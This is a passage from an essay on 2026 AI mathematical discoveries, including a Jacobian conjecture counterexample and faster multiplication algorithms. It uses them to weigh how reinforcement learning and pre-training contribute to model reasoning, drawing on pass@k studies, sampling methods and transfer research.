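$$\begin{aligned}
&(1+xy)^3z+y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy),\\
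&y+3x(1+xy)^2z+3xy^2(4+3xy),\\
&2x-3x^2y-x^3z.
\end{aligned}$$

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends $(0,0,-\tfrac14)$, $(1,-\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$ and $(-1,\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$ to the same point, $(-\tfrac14,0,0)$. Anyone who knows some algebra can check this quickly, but finding the map was much harder. For the determinant of a map of this degree to be constant, about 1,300 coefficients have to vanish, while a polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao therefore thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

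The formula is based on a simpler idea. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic, but different pairs can give the same cubic. For example, $(t-1)(t-2)(t-3)$ is $t-1$ times one quadratic, $t-2$ times another and $t-3$ times a third, so three inputs share one output. If the cubic changes slightly, its roots move slightly, and it is still clear which root belonged to the linear factor. The multiplication is therefore reversible nearby, provided the two factors share no root and have a suitable scale. It is harder to choose a set of such pairs that polynomials can convert into ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao can verify that this works but has no fully satisfying geometric explanation.

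Computer-checked proofs appeared on the day of the announcement. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) independently checked the map in another proof system. They report that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Fable with work leading to the map. This doesn't establish how much Alpöge steered the model, so the unit distance proof is better evidence of what a model can do alone.

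It is also less clear what most mathematicians had expected. The blog post *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) describes asking Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, about this a couple of days after the discovery. Claude replied that the question had a false premise, because nobody had found a counterexample. Its training text presumably contained no report of one, and this is the kind of answer that the majority argument predicts. But the same company's models could also help to find the counterexample. The task probably made the difference, because a model asked for a map has something to calculate and test, whereas a model asked about the state of a field draws on what people have written.

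### Multiplying in fewer than n log n steps

The school method takes about $n^2$ steps to multiply two $n$-digit numbers. In 1971, Schönhage and Strassen found a method that takes about $n\log n\log\log n$, and they predicted that $n\log n$ was possible. David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven later found an $n\log n$ method. CNRS, the French research agency, reported that the remaining problem was to prove that no quicker method exists.

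OpenAI's model found a quicker one. On 6 October, the company released a large collection of results from an internal model, which it introduced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. One paper gives a multiplication algorithm that takes about

$$n(\log n)^{1-\varepsilon},\qquad \varepsilon=2^{-182}$$

steps. This has no practical use, since even for numbers with a trillion digits the saving is less than one part in 10⁵⁴. The theoretical change is large, however. As $n$ grows without limit, $(\log n)^{\varepsilon}$ eventually exceeds $\log\log n$, the whole factor separating the method of 1971 from $n\log n$. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, says that $n\log n$ was "widely believed to be optimal". Most of the other results in the release, he adds, were at least supposed to be true.

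This result was the least thoroughly checked of the three. Harvey spent two weeks studying it, mainly by questioning another AI model, and understood a small fraction of the paper. He judged the result plausible but hadn't verified the details, and on 20 October he knew of no computer-checked proof. The same release included a method that takes fewer than $n\log n$ steps for the Fourier transform, a calculation central to fast multiplication. In November, OpenAI went further and showed that the transform needs only about $n\sqrt{\log n}$ operations in the standard theoretical model. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that an outsider rebuilt and rechecked it.

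OpenAI said that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). The company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published 372 groups of results, or roughly one group for every eleven problems (TechSpot, 2026, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*).

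Other results also went against expectations. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) lists a problem about quantum computers that he helped pose in 2007 and whose answer was the opposite of what most researchers expected. Later that month, OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard certain logic problems are, with a Lean proof described in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). In November it disproved the long-standing conjecture that multiplying two matrices takes little more time than writing them down. Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) explains that this proof is partly machine-checked.

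Many of the results confirmed what experts already believed, but a new proof of a popular conjecture does more than repeat it. In November, Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalised Riemann Hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Riemann had thought his original hypothesis very probable in 1859, but no text contained the argument. Aaronson (2026) mocked the phrase "stochastic parrots" in his title, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*.

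### What the discoveries refute

Felin and Holweg's strict claim is false for systems built on next-token pre-training. The models reached answers that no text contained, including some that contradicted the prevailing view. Felin and Holweg allow for a random fluke, but Tao's count of equations makes luck a very poor explanation for the Jacobian map, and luck doesn't explain hundreds of proofs. The unit distance proof also combines number theory and geometry, which is unexpected given Chollet's comments in March that models are poor at recombination.

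But no base model produced these results. OpenAI describes the model behind the unit distance result as a "general-purpose reasoning model" and published an abridged version of the reasoning the model wrote before its proof. Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning and let them reason at length. Pre-training is the obvious source of the model's knowledge of class field towers, but that doesn't mean pre-training also gave it the ability to use them on Erdős's problem.

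### Learning from attempts

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem several times and a program checks each attempt, for example by comparing the final number with a known answer or running the model's code on test cases. In one common version, each correct attempt gets a reward of 1 and each incorrect one gets 0. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then makes the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt counts for +0.75 and each incorrect one for −0.25.

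If all 16 attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has a 0.16% chance of succeeding at least once in 16. What reinforcement learning can teach therefore depends on what the model could already do occasionally.

McGoldrick compares a chess program that predicts a grandmaster's move with an idealised engine that has explored every possible game and picks the move most likely to win. He argues that reinforcement learning similarly lets a language model learn from ideas that its training data never contained. Reinforcement learning does differ from pre-training in this way, but a language model explores only the attempts it generates, and pre-training largely determines those at first. Researchers disagree about how far repeated training can take the model beyond those early attempts.

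### Giving the base model more attempts

The main evidence uses a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of solving the problem is

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model attempts four problems, with success rates of 50%, 10%, 5% and 2% per attempt. Reinforcement learning raises the first three to 95%, 70% and 30%, but lowers the last to zero. The average scores are:

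| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 49% |
| 10 | 56% | 74% |
| 100 | 97% | 75% |

The trained model is much better for someone who wants one answer, but the base model eventually solves more problems.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts, but with many attempts the base models caught up and often overtook them. On 30 problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, one base model with 7 billion parameters solved 23, including all 19 that its trained version solved. The base models also gave fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions.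 Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training mostly makes a model sample good solutions more reliably, and narrows the range of problems it can solve. Training on a stronger model's written reasoning, by contrast, added new abilities.

Guessing could explain part of this result. Every answer in that competition is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of finding the right one at least once. Yue and colleagues read some of the base models' solutions to hard problems and found valid reasoning, so guessing can't explain all of it. But *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted an attempt as correct only if the answer was right and another model judged the reasoning sound. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on recent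 competition problems, even with many attempts.

A high pass@k also helps a user only if there is a way to identify the successful attempt. Someone who receives 100 different answers and can't check them is not much better off. A long proof could take an impractical number of attempts, even if the base model can in principle produce it. If a proof takes 200 steps and a base model gets each one right 90% of the time, it will succeed about once in 1.4 billion attempts. Raising the rate per step to 99% brings that to about one in seven.

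### Better sampling without more training

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, got much better answers from base models without training them or checking any answers. They raised the probability of each whole answer to a power, whereas lowering the temperature in ordinary sampling adjusts the probabilities one token at a time.

Suppose a model can start with step A, at 60%, or step B, at 40%. A leads to six different answers with a probability of 10% each, while B leads to a single answer with a probability of 40%. Ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.25 raises the probability of each possible next step to the power of 4, so it starts with A 84% of the time. Karan and Du's method applies the same power to the probability of each whole answer. B's answer gets a weight of 0.4⁴ and each of A's answers gets 0.1⁴, so the method picks B's answer 98% of the time. It avoids openings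 that spread the probability over many continuations. Calculating the exact weights would mean listing every possible answer, so the method repeatedly rewrites parts of a draft and decides whether to keep each change, which takes several times the usual computation.

Their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that had already seen a great deal of mathematics, were:

| Method | Competition mathematics | Programming |
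|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 50% | 33% |
| Low temperature | 69% | 51% |
| Whole-answer sampling | 75% | 57% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 79% | 54% |

Most of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning therefore came from abilities that the base model already had. But these were standard test problems with known answers, and nobody has shown that sampling alone can produce an original proof from a base model. The method also still favours the model's most probable outputs. Like voting among weak chess players, it helps when errors are scattered, but it makes an error more common when that error is already widespread.

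### Longer training

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) argues that studies like Yue and colleagues' stopped training too soon and covered too few kinds of problem. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and following instructions. Training limited how far the model's probabilities could move from those of a reference model, and the researchers periodically reset the reference model so that progress could continue. On some logic puzzles, the starting model failed however many attempts it had, while the trained one usually succeeded. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest.

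This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can add abilities, but the starting model had already learned from a stronger model's written reasoning, so the comparison with pre-training isn't clean. On some mathematics tests, long training also failed to raise, or even lowered, the model's score when it was allowed many attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found. The two studies are compatible if reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at familiar kinds of problem, but can build new skills with long enough training on unfamiliar ones. A model that learns to solve easy puzzles can then occasionally solve harder ones, and training can reinforce those successes.

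The Jacobian counterexample would be a good test of this, because a computer can check a candidate map in moments. Anthropic could give the base version of Fable 5 millions of attempts and compare its success rate with the finished model's, provided the base model's training text ended before July. If the base model found a counterexample even once in a million attempts, that would strongly support Yue and colleagues' view. Repeated failure would be harder to interpret, since base models may not keep working on a problem long enough.

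### Is the correctness signal what matters?

One attractive explanation of the mathematical results is that pre-training ties a model to its corpus and a signal of correctness frees it. Such a signal supplies some of the ground truth that Sutton says language models lack. The example of Australia's capital shows why it could matter. Suppose a base model gives Sydney 60% and Canberra 40%, and a check rewards only Canberra. In the idealised form of post-training described earlier, a reward worth $r/\beta=3$ multiplies Canberra's weight by about 20:

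$$\frac{0.4\,e^{3}}{0.4\,e^{3}+0.6}\approx 0.93$$

So a correctness signal can reverse a majority of wrong answers, while favouring likely answers only strengthens it. Krestnikov's models had the most trouble in this situation, where one consistent error was at least as common as the truth.

However, higher scores after reinforcement learning don't prove that a model learned from the rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct rewards and raised its score on a mathematics test by 29 percentage points. When they gave rewards at random, the score still rose by 21 points. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so most of that improvement must have come from habits the model already had, such as working through problems in code. The gain from random rewards largely disappeared in models from other families.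 Qwen may also have seen some of the test questions in pre-training, which would make the correct answers unusually easy to bring out.

A correctness signal isn't always necessary either. With only next-token training, the Othello models recovered a hidden board, and Treutlein and colleagues' models identified a hidden city. A signal during training also doesn't explain how a model solves a problem that nobody has solved. OpenAI's unit distance model had no known solution to check its work against. It must have been able to judge its own steps well enough to abandon bad ideas, and it could have learned this from pre-training, reinforcement learning or both.

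Most plausibly, pre-training supplies the facts and many of the methods, while reinforcement learning makes a model much better at combining them over a long argument. Rewarding correct answers probably matters most when the popular answer is a consistent mistake. No published experiment separates these contributions for the 2026 discoveries. A good experiment would give three copies of the same base model equal amounts of extra training, rewarding one for correct answers, another for agreeing with its own most common answer and the third at random. It would then test all three on problems where the popular answer is wrong.

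### Questions without an automatic check

Even in mathematics, automatic checks are less common than they may seem. In February, OpenAI tried an internal model on ten research problems from the First Proof challenge, and noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes the company's warning that some of the October results without Lean proofs "could have issues". If models learn mostly from problems with short, checkable answers, they already have to generalise to write a correct proof in ordinary prose. OpenAI's announcement of the unit distance proof doesn't describe the rewards used in training, so it is hard to know how far the model had to generalise.

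In other subjects, parts of a question may be checkable even when the whole isn't. A historian's account of a cabinet crisis might imply something about letters that an archive has not yet released, and a claim about a tax might imply a forecast of employment. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on forecasting questions, using what later happened as the reward. Its accuracy matched or exceeded that of a much stronger reasoning model, and its probabilities were better calibrated. But outcomes can take years to arrive, and they rarely show what would have happened under a different policy.

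No later event will show whether it is wrong to eat meat, so for questions like this developers have to rely on the judgements of people or other models. If seven raters in ten reward the conventional answer and three reward an unusual one, the conventional answer gets a higher average reward and training makes it more common. A preference for familiar wording can narrow the model's answers further. The majority argument then applies to the raters instead of the web. Raters can still improve a model if they reward the reasons given and not only the conclusion, because judging an argument is often easier than inventing it, and they may recognise a good objection that they wouldn't have thought of themselves.

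Evidence that gains in checkable subjects carry over to others is mixed. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 reasoning models and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics improved little elsewhere. Transfer also depended on the training method. When they trained the same 14-billion-parameter model only on mathematics, reinforcement learning generally preserved or improved its other abilities, while imitating worked solutions often damaged them.

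Some apparent transfer between fields may come from better sampling. In Karan and Du's experiment, lowering the base model's temperature raised its programming score from 33% to 51%, and reinforcement learning on mathematics raised it from 33% to 54%. Studies of transfer should therefore compare the trained model with the base model sampled in the best available way.

There is less evidence from open-ended work. When OpenAI introduced o1-preview in 2024, human raters preferred its answers to GPT-4o's in mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not in personal writing. This test measured raters' preferences, so it can't show whether the model's judgement on disputed questions had improved. For a better test, researchers could take a model trained by reinforcement learning only on mathematics and ask it about historical events where newly opened archives have overturned the accepted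 account. If the model hadn't seen the archives but still favoured their version more often than its base model did, skills learned from checkable problems would have helped it go beyond the common view in a field without an answer key.
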